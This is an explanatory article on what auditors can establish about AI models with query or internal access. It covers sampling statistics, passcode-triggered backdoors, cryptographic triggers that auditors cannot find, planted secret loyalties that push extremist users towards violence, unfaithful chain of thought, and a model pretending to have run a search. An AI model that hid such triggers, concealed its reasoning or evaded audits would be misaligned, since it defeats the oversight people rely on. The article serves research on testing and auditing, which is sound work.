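# What an Auditor Can Establish About an AI Model With and Without Access to Its Internals

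## Query access, full access and the kinds of claim an auditor can make

An AI audit is a structured examination of an AI system against some standard, usually by people who do not work for its developer. The standard may be a law or the developer's public statements about the product. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines audits of the most capable models as independent verification of a developer's safety and security claims, with "deep, secure access to non-public information". By contrast, *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers often let outside evaluators send queries and read the answers but not look inside the model. Other developers publish their models' complete files for download, so anyone can look inside them.

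Full access to a model answers some, but not all, of the questions that query access leaves open. An auditor can inspect every part of a downloaded model and still not understand it. Chatting with a model is sometimes enough to prove a claim conclusively.

### How a language model turns text into an answer

A language model produces text one token at a time. A token is a word or a fragment of a word. Software splits the input into tokens and converts each one into a long list of numbers, which then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer adds information from earlier tokens to each token's list, a step called attention, and then transforms each list separately. Nearly all of this is multiplication and addition, and the numbers the model multiplies by are its weights. Training sets the weights by running the model on enormous amounts of text and adjusting each weight in the direction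 that improves the model's predictions of the next token. The weights stay fixed after training.

Activations are the lists of numbers that the layers compute as they process an input, and each new input produces new ones. The weights are like a computer program's code, and the activations are like the contents of memory while the program runs. But nobody wrote the weights, and a single weight rarely has a meaning that one could look up, so they are harder to read than code.

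After the last layer, the model has a score (a "logit") for every token in its vocabulary. To turn these scores into probabilities, the software raises the constant *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. If there were only three candidate tokens, with scores of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be about 67, 24 and 9 per cent. The software then picks one token, usually by a random draw with these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation for the next token. Because of the draw, the same question can get different answers, so an auditor who asks it once has only one sample of the model's behaviour.

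Many recent models write out some reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. The model generates these tokens the same way as any others, and each becomes part of the input for those that follow. The chain of thought therefore serves as working memory as well as output, but nothing in this procedure guarantees that it describes the computation behind the answer.

### What each kind of access allows

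Engineers call a device a black box if they know only its inputs and outputs. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) borrows this vocabulary from software testing and adds two terms of its own, "de facto white-box" and "outside-the-box".

| Access | What the auditor sees | What the auditor can do |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs for inputs of the auditor's choice | Run test sets; search for inputs that cause failures |
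| Grey-box | Also some internal information, such as token probabilities or some activations | Also use that information to guide the search |
| De facto white-box | The results of any computation on the model, which stays on the developer's servers | Everything in the next row, except copy the weights |
| White-box | Weights, activations and gradients | Also compute attacks, study internal mechanisms, change the model and fine-tune it |
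| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documents, deployment details, results of internal tests | Trace a problem to the data or method behind it; aim tests better |

A gradient is a set of numbers, one for each input value or weight, that gives how much the output would change if that value changed slightly. Fine-tuning is further training on a small set of extra examples. Outside-the-box access is independent of the other rows, since an auditor can receive the documents with or without the weights.

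Researchers disagree about where to draw the lines between black-box, grey-box and white-box access. Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning as a white-box technique. Charnock and colleagues, who include Casper, classify fine-tuning on the auditor's own data as grey-box and access to the raw chain of thought as black-box. The simplest rule is to call access grey-box once it includes anything beyond the model's final answers, which would cover both reasoning traces and a fine-tuning service.

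Casper and colleagues argue against relying on queries, beginning with the number of possible inputs. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^50 different ten-token prompts. Auditors must therefore guess which inputs matter, and they will miss failures that ordinary test questions do not trigger. Their guesses also bias the result, and a developer who knows the test can correct the model's answers to those questions without fixing the underlying flaw. Auditors with only query access also cannot examine the system's components separately. A commercial service often wraps the model in filters that block certain requests, so when a dangerous question is refused, the auditor may not know whether the model or a filter refused it.

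With the weights, an auditor can compute gradients and use them to construct inputs that make the model fail, where a black-box search has to grope. Casper and colleagues point out that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, both closed models, came from exactly this procedure: researchers computed the attack on an open model and then tried it on the closed one. Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that safety training had only covered over. And there is the prospect of evidence that something is missing. Suppose the worry is that a model flatters its users' politics. By queries, the auditor can only collect conversations and look for flattery. With the activations, the auditor can train a classifier to tell from them whether the user came across as conservative or liberal. If no classifier could do it, the model would have nothing on which to base the flattery, and that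 would be stronger evidence than any pile of harmless transcripts. (The word "no" carries a lot of weight there, since the failure of one classifier may only show that it was a poor one.)

An auditor can use documents and data to answer questions that are hard to answer from queries or weights. Casper and colleagues cite audits that found hateful and child-abuse material in widely used training sets. They also note that an auditor who has a record of the developer's own tests can spend time on what those tests left out.

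Casper and colleagues survey techniques. They did not give the same task to auditors with and without a model's weights and compare what they found. They acknowledge that methods for reading concepts out of a model's internals are imperfect and that nobody has yet scaled a thorough analysis to large models. They conclude that auditors should disclose what access they had, and that deep access is "necessary but not sufficient for rigor". Google argued the opposite when it lobbied the European Union over its draft AI Act in 2021. It said there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to its source code, such as input/output auditing. Casper and colleagues fairly call this unsubstantiated, but "necessary" is also too strong as a general rule, because the access an auditor needs depends on what they mean to assert.

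### Four kinds of claim

Some claims are about what a model **can do**. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) adopts a definition from philosophy, under which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed if it "tried", and separates competence (having the ability) from performance (showing it). Black-box access is often enough to establish that a model has a capability. For example, an auditor can observe the model writing a working exploit for a software flaw, and repeating the test can show that the success was not a fluke. Kaur's *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) quantifies the strength of such evidence. If a testing procedure has a probability *ε* of reporting a harmful output that the model cannot produce, one reproduced finding multiplies the odds that the model has the ability by 1/*ε*, which is a factor of 20 when *ε* is 5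 per cent.

An auditor learns much less about a model's ability from its failures than from its successes. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) give an example in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. On a benchmark of security flaws, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5 per cent of the buffer overflows, errors in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory. Another team then gave the same model better scaffolding, the software around a model that supplies tools and organises its work. With it, the model exploited 71 per cent at the first attempt and all of them when it had several attempts. The 5 per cent had therefore measured the testers' set-up as much as the model. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) says it is now widely accepted that tests set only a lower bound on capability. It adds that any claim that a model cannot do something is only as good as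 the effort spent trying to get the model to do it.

A claim about **how often** a model does something, by contrast, is meaningful only under stated conditions. "The model gives harmful answers 1 per cent of the time" leaves out which prompts were used and who judged the answers. Kaur argues that such a rate depends on the prompting method, the scoring rule, the threat being considered and the sampling method as well as on the model. A stricter judge will therefore raise the harm rate of an unchanged model. Within fixed conditions, ordinary statistics apply. If a model answers 60 per cent of a sample of security questions correctly, Barnett and Thiergart accept that one can expect about the same on further questions from the same set. They do not accept that this result carries over to real attacks, which are not drawn from a question set. Queries suit claims about rates well, though the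 number an auditor needs rises steeply as the behaviour gets rarer.

A model's outputs may not reveal why it makes its decisions. A model that screens loan applications may approve men and women at the same rate because it ignores sex, or because it uses sex in two ways that happen to cancel out among the applicants tested. In the second case, the approval rates could differ once a different group of people applies. Casper and colleagues likewise warn that a system can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination and still have a bias in its underlying reasoning. An outsider can change one detail of the input and watch the decision, but they note that explanations built this way often misidentify causes, and that language models' own accounts of their decisions tend to be unfaithful. The difficulty is partly one of principle. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, showed that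 indefinitely many different electrical networks can produce any given pattern of external behaviour. An auditor can narrow down which mechanism produces a model's outputs only by examining its internals or experimenting on them.

The most demanding claim is that a model **never** does something. It covers every possible input, so a single counterexample refutes it, and good answers prove it only if the auditor has tested every input. It differs from the claim that the model *cannot* do the thing, since training may keep a model from using an ability it has. Barnett and Thiergart discuss tests that give a model an apparent chance to do harm unobserved. A model that takes the chance has shown a dangerous tendency, but one that declines may be harmless or may have recognised the test. A claim of "never" should also specify which version of the model it covers, because later fine-tuning can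 change what the model is disposed to do.

### A program with a passcode

The claims an auditor can make depend on their access. For example, a small program might take a four-digit code with every request and behave properly for every code except one, which makes it delete the user's files.

An auditor who can only run the program may have to try all 10,000 codes. An auditor who began with even odds on whether a bad code existed, and then saw 5,000 clean tries, should still put the chance at one in three. The auditor can say the program never deletes files only after trying all 10,000 codes, and only if the program treats a code the same way every time. If it also checks the date, it could pass every test on Monday and delete files on Tuesday. This method is impractical for longer codes. A code of twelve random letters and digits, counting capitals separately, has about 3 × 10^21 possibilities,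 and trying them all at a million per second would take about 100 million years.

If the auditor has the source code and finds a line that compares the input with "4071", the auditor can tell from it that the program can delete files and that a match causes it to. The program does so for one in 10,000 randomly chosen codes, and every time for somebody who has the right one, so the claim that it never deletes files is false. A longer code would be no harder to find, since the auditor can read twelve characters as easily as four.

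The programmer could have hidden the secret code better by storing only its hash. A hash function scrambles any input into a string of fixed length, and nobody knows a practical way to reverse a good one. Login systems use such functions to avoid storing passwords. The program can hash whatever the user types and compare the result with the stored hash, so the secret code never appears in the source. The auditor can still see the hidden branch and what it does, which is enough to rule out calling the program safe, but can't read off the input that triggers it. If the secret code is four digits, a laptop can hash all 10,000 candidates in well under a second. If it is twelve random characters, the auditor is back to the 100-million-year search, even with full access to the source.

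So an auditor with full access may answer a question immediately or find it nearly as hard as it was from outside, depending on how the system is built and what the auditor wants to know. A language model is harder to read than either version of the program because its weights contain no explicit "if" statements.

### Moore's experiments on sealed machines

The mathematics behind the outside auditor's difficulty goes back to "Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines", a 1956 paper by the mathematician Edward F. Moore on what an experimenter can learn about a device without opening it. Moore's machines have a finite number of internal states, each with a fixed output. A fixed table determines the next state from the current state and the input. The experimenter chooses the inputs and sees the outputs, but never sees the states.

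Moore proved that no finite experiment can identify such a machine if the experimenter knows nothing else about it. For any machine and any finite series of tests, some other machine would give the same results but behave differently later. One example is the original machine with an added counter that runs for longer than the experiment and changes the output when it runs out.

In this scheme, the passcode becomes a keypad lock that reads a continuous stream of digits. The lock needs only five states, one for each possible number of correct digits so far, from zero to four. There are 10,000 such locks, one per code, and any two give identical outputs until the stream contains one of their codes. Because codes can overlap, a stream of 10,003 digits can contain all of them, compared with 40,000 digits for typing them one after another, but no stream can be appreciably shorter. Adding a digit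 to the code adds one state to the lock and makes the search ten times as long. Even a tight limit on a machine's size can therefore leave the experimenter with more testing than is practical.

Someone who has the lock's table of states can read the code from it. The only thing they don't know is how many correct digits the last user left entered, and Moore also had a theorem for this situation. If a machine has *n* states and each pair of them can be told apart by some experiment, then *n*(*n* − 1)/2 inputs are enough to establish which state the machine ends up in. For the lock, that is ten inputs.

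Moore's result is the reason Casper and colleagues include the qualification "without additional assumptions" when they write that a finite number of queries cannot give guarantees about a black-box system. An auditor may assume, for example, that the system has no hidden clock, or that the test questions resemble what users will ask. Such assumptions are often reasonable, but the query answers do not establish them. White-box access replaces some of them with facts, because the weights contain, in compressed form, a complete table of how the model responds to every prompt. Nobody can write that table out, since the ten-token prompts alone would fill 10^50 rows, so a claim about every prompt needs a proof that works directly from the weights.

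## What can be learned by sending queries and reading answers

If one transcript shows that a model can do something, reading the weights would add nothing to the proof. To estimate how often the model does it, an auditor draws inputs at random from some source and divides the number of bad answers by the number of inputs. The rate is harder to estimate when none of the answers are bad.

### Measuring a rate

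Kaur reanalyses a test from Anthropic's published document on its Claude 2 model. On four of the 328 prompts, the model's answer scored as more harmful than a standard refusal, a rate of 1.2 per cent with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.33 to 3.09 per cent. If Anthropic repeated the test many times with fresh prompts, at least 95 per cent of the intervals computed this way would contain the true rate. A few hundred queries were therefore enough to estimate the rate to within a factor of four.

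Anthropic drew five answers for each prompt, 1,640 in total, but reported only how many prompts had produced bad answers. Users receive individual answers, and readers can't calculate the share of bad ones from the published figures. On one of the four prompts, only about half of the model's answers were affected.

Asking the same prompt repeatedly matters most when an auditor wants a verdict on each prompt. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) compared 20 answers per prompt from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, varying the random seed and the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks tokens. A single answer agreed with the majority of the 20 for 92.5 per cent of prompts. With three answers per prompt, agreement rose to 95 per cent. An auditor who wants only the overall rate learns more from a fixed number of queries by using new prompts, because answers to the same prompt tend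 to agree and each repeat adds little.

### How many queries a rare behaviour takes

Suppose a model misbehaves on a fraction *p* of inputs. One random query misses the behaviour with probability 1 − *p*, and *m* independent queries all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)^*m*. The auditor wants this to be no more than some small number *η*, such as 0.05 for 95 per cent confidence. For small *p*, (1 − *p*)^*m* is very close to *e*^(−*pm*), so the auditor needs about

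*m* = ln(1/*η*) / *p*

queries. The natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3, so 95 per cent confidence takes about 3/*p* queries. If the model misbehaves on one input in 10,000, that is 30,000 queries. For 99 per cent confidence it is 46,000.

If *m* queries produce no failures, the auditor can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*m* (the "rule of three"). After 10,000 queries without a failure, the rate could still be 3 in 10,000, which would mean 300 failures a day in a service that handles a million conversations daily.

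Kaur calculated how often a faulty model would pass tests of various sizes without a single failure. The smallest test here has 520 prompts, the same number as AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests. The 2,100-prompt test is the size of the largest of the eight test sets that Kaur reviewed.

| True failure rate | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
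| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

Kaur does not dismiss such tests for this reason. If 299 prompts produce no failures, an auditor can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 100, and most of the eight sets are larger than that. The sets are too small to rule out rare failures, but an auditor can calculate before running the test how many times larger they would need to be.

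These figures apply to independent prompts, but test writers often produce many prompts from one template. If the prompts come in families of *k*, and answers within a family have correlation *ρ*, the usual correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*. With families of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, 10,000 prompts carry about as much information as 2,900 independent ones. The rule of three then gives an upper limit of about 1 in 1,000 instead of 3 in 10,000. Kaur treats this correction as a rough guide, but positive correlation within families certainly raises the limit.

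An auditor can also search for failures instead of sampling at random. Suppose a team's testing campaign would expose a dangerous behaviour in 90 per cent of the models that have it and raise a false alarm on 10 per cent of acceptable ones. If the team finds nothing, the odds that the model is dangerous fall by a factor of nine. Kaur calculates that a fixed test set would need about 4,400 prompts with no failures to shift the odds between failure rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000 by the same factor. But the whole campaign counts as a single trial, because each probe depends on earlier answers. The team can learn its 90 per cent figure only by running the same campaign on a model it knows has the behaviour. Kaur finds that laboratories often build such models but almost never report the success rate.

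A third approach is to extrapolate. Each query has its own probability of producing the behaviour, which may be tiny, and the highest probability in a sample of queries rises predictably as the sample grows. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure this trend in a small test and use it to forecast which failures would emerge with up to 1,000 times as many queries. The method would not work for a behaviour behind a passcode, because every query without the code has practically no chance of producing it, so there would be no trend to measure.

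### Test questions and real questions

The rates calculated above apply only to inputs drawn from the same source as the test inputs. If users' inputs come from a different source, a test that finds no failures puts no limit on how often the model fails in use. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car whose test data contain hardly any snow. A customer in a snowy region encounters snow on nearly every trip.

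For language models, Kaur compared AdvBench and another set of harmful requests with 9,089 real user queries. The test prompts had a textual similarity of about 0.18 to one another and less than 0.06 to the real queries. This difference is expected because the tests imitate attackers. They may resemble real attacks quite well, but nobody has published a large enough collection of real attacks to check.

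A developer can use its records of past conversations to estimate how often a new model will misbehave after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took conversations between ChatGPT users and an older OpenAI model, cut each one off after a user's message and had an unreleased model write the next reply. Automated graders counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these replies and, after the release, in real conversations with the new model. Across 60 comparisons from three releases, the forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale and generally agreed to within a factor of two to five.

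The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 concerned how often it would use the web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. They attribute most of this 21-fold error to differences between the replay software and the live product, and much less of it to the age of the conversations. Overall, their method did no better than assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as the last one, though it did better in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

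Replayed conversations also look less like a test, which matters because some models behave differently when they recognise one. But they can still miss rare events. Williams and colleagues point out that a simulation of a million conversations would probably miss a catastrophe that happens once in 10 million conversations. By the formula, the chance of missing it is about 90%.

Outside auditors rarely have a developer's records. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) of OpenAI tried the same method with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 released with their users' consent. They replayed about 100,000 of these conversations with each of five models, enough by the rule of three to expect to see any failure that occurs at least 3 times in 100,000. Their forecasts came within a factor of 11 of the rate in real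 traffic 95 per cent of the time. The errors were about 37 times larger for six kinds of misbehaviour found mostly in agentic work, in which a model uses tools and carries out long tasks. WildChat has few conversations of that sort. An outsider with public data can therefore estimate the rate of an ordinary chat failure to about the right order of magnitude, but can't yet do the same for agentic failures.

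### Lower bounds for any tester

Srivastava proves a set of theorems about how badly a mismatch between testing and use can mislead an auditor. They concern a model with a hidden switch, which gives the same answers as a safe model except on certain trigger inputs. Triggers make up a share *p* of the test inputs and a larger share *q* of the inputs in real use. Harm is scored from 0 to 1, and *L* is the difference in average harm between answers to triggers and answers to other inputs. The auditor has to estimate the average harm in real use.

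Take an auditor who draws *m* test inputs at random, without adapting them to the answers. However cleverly this auditor turns the answers into an estimate, the average error for either the safe model or the unsafe one is at least

(*qL*/4) × (1 − *p*)^*m*.

With probability (1 − *p*)^*m*, no query hits a trigger, and both models would give the same answers. The auditor must then give the same estimate for both, although their true harm differs by at least *qL*. The estimate is therefore wrong by at least *qL*/2 for one of them, so the average error over the two models is at least *qL*/4.

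Suppose that one in 10,000 test inputs is a trigger, but one in 10 real inputs is, and that *L* is 1. The safe model then does no harm, and the unsafe one does an average harm of 0.1. After 1,000 queries, the bound on the error is still 0.023, nearly a quarter of the difference between the two models. After 30,000 queries, it is about 0.001. The bound becomes weak at about the number of queries needed to hit a trigger.

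An adaptive auditor chooses each query based on earlier answers. To make this useless, Srivastava scatters the triggers over all possible inputs with a random hash function, so that no answer hints at where the next trigger lies. Each new query then has the same chance *p* of hitting one, and the error is at least (*pL*/4)(1 − *mp*). This bound is much weaker than the other one because it contains *p* in place of *q*. Triggers scattered at random are on average as rare in real use as in testing, so such a model does little harm. With the numbers from the example, the bound is never more than 0.000025.

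Srivastava needs cryptography to construct triggers that are common in use but that an adaptive auditor still cannot find. Users hold a secret key that lets them make trigger inputs at will, and an auditor without the key cannot find one with any practical number of queries. The proof relies on standard but unproven cryptographic assumptions. It also requires that the auditor cannot compute the model's secret function on inputs of their choice, since that alone would let them make triggers. An auditor with the weights might be able to locate the function and run it, so white-box access could remove this barrier.

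Srivastava also has a theorem on probes, simple classifiers that read one piece of information from a model's activations. Here the probe reads whether the hidden switch is on. Its quality *γ* is the share of triggers it recognises plus the share of other inputs it clears, minus 1. To estimate the harm in real use to within *r*, with a probability of error of at most *η*, it is enough to have

(18 / (*γ*²*r*²)) × ln(12/*η*)

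samples from real use, and as many test samples. The rarity of triggers in testing does not appear in the formula, and Srivastava takes this to show that probing bypasses the black-box barrier. But the theorem gives its auditor samples from real use, which the black-box auditor in the other theorems never gets, and a probe whose accuracy is already known. For a probe that is right 90 per cent of the time on both kinds of input, a margin of 0.05 and 95 per cent confidence, the formula gives about 62,000 samples of each kind. An auditor who simply scored the model's answers on samples from real use would need about 740 by the standard inequality (Hoeffding's) on which Srivastava's own proof rests. The advantage in the theorem therefore comes from the real-use samples, and it does not show that access to the weights beats queries.

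All these theorems concern models that Srivastava constructed to be as hard to test as possible. They do not imply that ordinary training produces such models.

### An audit of models with a secret loyalty

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, tried black-box methods on three versions of the open model Qwen-2.5, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights, in which they had planted a hidden behaviour. If a user holds extreme views and wants to act on them in a way that would help one particular politician, the model encourages the user, even towards violence. Otherwise it behaves like a normal assistant. The behaviour appeared in about 70 per cent of new conversations that met these conditions. It appeared in at most one in 40 conversations about the same politician without the extreme intent, and in at most one in 100 where the extremist supported somebody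 else.

Lamerton and Roger then audited the models at five levels of prior knowledge. The static techniques in the table used prompts they had written in advance.

| Level | What the auditor knows | Detection by static techniques |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| 2 | Also that a model can be secretly loyal to someone | 0% |
| 3 | Also the conditions that activate the loyalty | 0% |
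| 4 | The politician, but not the conditions | 0–17% |
| 5 | Both the politician and the conditions | 0–33% |

The auditor had five static techniques: asking the model directly about its loyalties, writing the opening words of its answer, writing the opening of a supposedly private scratchpad, dropping the chat format so that the model continued a plain text, and letting the model write the user's messages as well as its own. Many commercial chat services allow only direct questions, so auditors with black-box access often have fewer options than this. Direct questioning was the most successful technique at level 4, where it exposed the 7-billion-weight model in 5 of 30 attempts.

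Each percentage rests on 30 answers, from ten prompts with three draws each. Zero out of 30 is compatible with a true detection rate of up to 11 per cent. Pooling the five techniques gives 150 answers per model and level and lowers that limit to 2 per cent, though repeated draws from the same prompts are not fully independent. The language model grading the answers was instructed to count one only if it revealed the right politician, the right kind of user and the encouragement of extreme acts, so a vague admission of loyalty scored as a miss. The criteria were this strict because models under this sort of questioning often invent secret objectives. Even so, Lamerton and Roger rejected a third of the grader's positive findings when they checked them by hand.

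They also used Petri, an automated auditor in which one language model holds whole conversations with another and looks for misconduct. It ran 20 conversations per model and level, and the loyalty did not surface at levels 1 to 3. At level 5, human readers found loyal-looking behaviour in 40 to 50 per cent of conversations with the three models, but also in 70 per cent of conversations with the smallest Qwen model before anything had been planted in it. An auditor who saw only those transcripts would have wrongly concluded that this unmodified model had a planted loyalty.

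A comparison between politicians gives better evidence. Lamerton and Roger repeated the level 5 static audit of the 7-billion-weight model with the names of four other politicians. They detected a loyalty in 18 per cent of answers for the politician the model was actually loyal to, and in 4 to 8 per cent for the others. An auditor could in principle run this comparison for every plausible politician and condition. With 200 politicians, 50 conditions and 20 conversations for each pair, this would take 200,000 conversations, and the list might still not include the right condition.

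The experiment tried the testing procedure on models known to have the behaviour, a check that Kaur found missing from most safety reports. The procedure almost never succeeded at levels 1 to 3, so when it finds nothing in another model, that is hardly any evidence that the model lacks a narrow loyalty. Lamerton and Roger tried no white-box methods, so the experiment doesn't show whether an auditor with the weights would have done better. Other researchers built AuditBench, a collection of models with planted behaviours, to make that comparison. Lamerton and Roger had some success with outside-the-box access, in this case to training data. A language model rated 100 conversations from one set of training data, and five of the seven it rated most concerning came from the planted material.

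### An audit of clinical models by queries alone

A blinded test on medical models produced very different results. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) used data from a real trial to build eight models, including logistic regressions, tree-based models and small neural networks. The models use 25 facts about a stroke patient to predict the risk of death, or of the combined outcome "death or dependency", within six months. Liu and Yang then made three flawed copies of each model. One underestimated the risk for a group of patients, one reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and one had a sudden jump in risk at an arbitrary age, blood pressure or delay before treatment. The auditor was GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI. It could run calculations and request predictions for invented patients, but it could not see inside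 the models and was not told which ones had flaws.

The auditor found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. The three runs on each model always agreed, so the effective sample is 24 flawed models, of which it caught 23 (96 per cent, with a confidence interval of 80 to 99 per cent). The model it missed had the mildest of the reversed risk factors. A conventional program that Liu and Yang wrote for this task caught all 24, but they knew which kinds of flaw to expect when they wrote it.

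GPT-6 Astra also reported many other problems. Of the 1,089 reports that Liu and Yang could check against the models, 60 per cent failed a test the two had fixed in advance. Most of the failed reports described something real but small, but 15 per cent of all the checkable reports described something Liu and Yang could not find in the model. GPT-6 Astra reported more problems in models without a planted flaw, an average of 17 per run, than in models with one, where the average was 10. The order of the list helped, because the planted flaw came first in 68 of the 69 successful runs. A human reader could also have a program check each reported problem with further queries.

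Liu and Yang made only a small comparison with white-box access. For two unflawed neural networks, they gave GPT-6 Astra the weights as well and had it write a simplified formula for what each network computes. The formula accounted for 95.1 per cent of the variation in the network's predictions with the weights and 94.7 per cent without them. They did not test whether the weights would help find flaws in these models.

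In a companion study, *Computation, not weight access*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained networks with up to 38,401 weights on simulated patients and planted an unusual relationship in most of them. When GPT-6 Astra had a tool for calculations, it recovered the relationship in all 27 runs where the tool held the weights and in all 12 where the tool returned only predictions. When it had to read the weights as plain text without the tool, it succeeded every time on networks with 353 weights but in only four of six runs on networks with 3,457. Being able to calculate improved its results, but also having access to the weights did not measurably improve them further.

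The contrast with the secret loyalty has a lot to do with *p*. Most of the clinical flaws changed the prediction for a sizeable share of patients, and even the narrowest that Liu and Yang list affected 1 per cent. By the rule of three, a random sample of 300 patients would very probably include at least one affected patient, and the auditor could request predictions for a whole table of patients at once. It also received an exact number for each patient, so it could see directly how a small change to one input affected the prediction. The loyalty appears only when a conversation combines one politician with one kind of user, and there are far more ways to write a conversation than to fill in 25 medical fields. Liu and Yang also told their auditor which three kinds of problem to look for, and they acknowledge that their test does not show what the auditor would find without that hint.

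## What token probabilities, reasoning traces and fine-tuning add

An auditor who reads one answer at a time needs thousands of queries to catch a rare failure, partly because each answer is a single random draw. Developers can provide extra access that reduces the number of queries needed or reveals things the answers don't. Charnock and colleagues sort this access into levels in their taxonomy for outside tests of dangerous capabilities. AL1 allows basic assurance, AL2 allows more targeted tests, and AL3 adds activations and gradients. The table lists types of extra access from the first two levels.

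| Extra access | Level | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Raw chain of thought | AL1 | Telling refusals and apparent underperformance from real limits; looking for dangerous reasoning |
| A version without safety training, or with the filters off | AL1 | Measuring ability without refusals; estimating how much the filters protect |
| Token probabilities | AL2 | Estimating rates from fewer samples |
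| Control over sampling | AL2 | Interpreting and checking the developer's own results |
| Fine-tuning on the auditor's data | AL2 | Bringing out hidden abilities, for a better estimate of the most the model can do |

### Token probabilities

Suppose an auditor asks a question that the model should answer with "No", and the probability of "Yes" is 0.001. An auditor who can only sample answers would need 1,000 on average to see one "Yes", and about 3,000 for a 95 per cent chance of seeing one. Estimating the probability with a standard error of 10 per cent of its value would take about 100,000 samples. If the service returns token probabilities, the auditor can read the probability from a single query.

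An auditor can calculate the probability of an answer several tokens long by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. If the first token of a bad five-token answer has a probability of 0.001 and the other four have 0.9 each, the answer's probability is about 0.00066. The chance of a bad answer in any wording is higher, because the model could also have given the same bad answer in other words.

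Token probabilities are less useful for models that reason before answering, because the probability of the final answer then depends on the reasoning that came before it. If one chain of thought in 1,000 leads to "Yes" and the rest lead firmly to "No", the auditor will usually see a probability near zero for "Yes" and will still need to draw about 1,000 samples to find the exception. The live product's settings also affect how often an answer appears. A temperature of 0.5 in effect squares the probabilities and rescales them, which turns a one-in-1,000 chance of "Yes" into about one in a million. Each probability also applies to only one prompt, so token probabilities don't help an auditor find a behaviour triggered by an unknown passcode.

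### Starting the answer and dropping the chat format

Some services let the auditor write the first words of the model's answer. The model continues from that text, so the auditor can start the answer with "Yes" and see what follows. If the model then gives working instructions for something harmful, the auditor has shown that it can produce them. To estimate how often the model would give such an answer without the supplied opening, the auditor has to multiply the share of continuations that are harmful by the probability that the model would write that opening itself. If 80 per cent of the continuations are harmful and the opening has a probability of 0.001, harmful answers with that opening make up 0.08 per cent of all answers.

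An auditor may also be able to drop the chat format. Software normally wraps a conversation in markers that show whose turn it is, and developers do most safety training on text with these markers. Without them, a chat model tends to continue its input as if it were a page from a book or website, and may complete a document that it would refuse to write on request.

Lamerton and Roger tried both techniques on their secretly loyal models. Either technique may produce fabricated answers, because almost any model will complete a sentence that begins "My secret goal is". An auditor can get a baseline by trying the same openings on a model without the suspected trait. Charnock and colleagues' taxonomy lists neither technique, so an auditor who wants them should ask for them by name.

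### Raw chain of thought

If a model fails a hacking task, its chain of thought may show that it tried and got stuck, or that it could have gone on but chose to refuse. Only the first is evidence of a limit on its ability. A trace in which the model plans to cheat is also much better evidence of intent than a suspicious answer alone.

It is harder to draw conclusions from a trace that looks innocent. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, describe three ways in which a trace can fail to reflect the computation behind an answer. The model may settle on the answer first and then write a justification. It may need the extra tokens to carry out a computation that their wording does not describe. Or its choice of words may encode information that a reader would not notice.

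Each problem has its own test. The auditor can plant a hint in the question and check whether the trace acknowledges it, damage the trace and check whether the answer gets worse, or paraphrase the trace and check whether performance drops. The last two tests require the auditor to be able to edit the trace as well as read it. Davies and Bearman found that no leading developer publishes results from a full set of such tests.

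Most of the evidence on whether reasoning traces reveal what influenced a model's answer comes from tests with planted hints. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) reports that models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) disclosed their use of a hint in well under 20 per cent of cases.

In *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026) ran a similar test on eleven newer models. They gave each model 60 hard science questions that it could normally answer, with a wrong answer planted as a hint in the text around each question. They measured how often the model switched to the planted answer without acknowledging the hint, and subtracted how often it chose that answer when there was no hint. The difference ranged from 3 percentage points for two open models, gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron3-120B, to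 38 points for GPT-5.5.

When models had to do a calculation to decode the hint, unacknowledged use fell close to the baseline for most of them, and GPT-5.5's excess dropped to 5 points. The likely explanation is that a model can do only so much computation in one pass through its layers, and has to do anything longer through written tokens, which an auditor can see. But Dhoot and colleagues acknowledge that models may instead be less inclined to follow a hint once they have to reason about it openly.

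Models differ in how much they can compute without writing anything down. Most of the eleven models tested needed written reasoning to multiply large numbers, but written reasoning raised Claude Opus 4.8's accuracy by at most 12 points. An auditor therefore can't assume that if one model needs written reasoning for a task, another will too.

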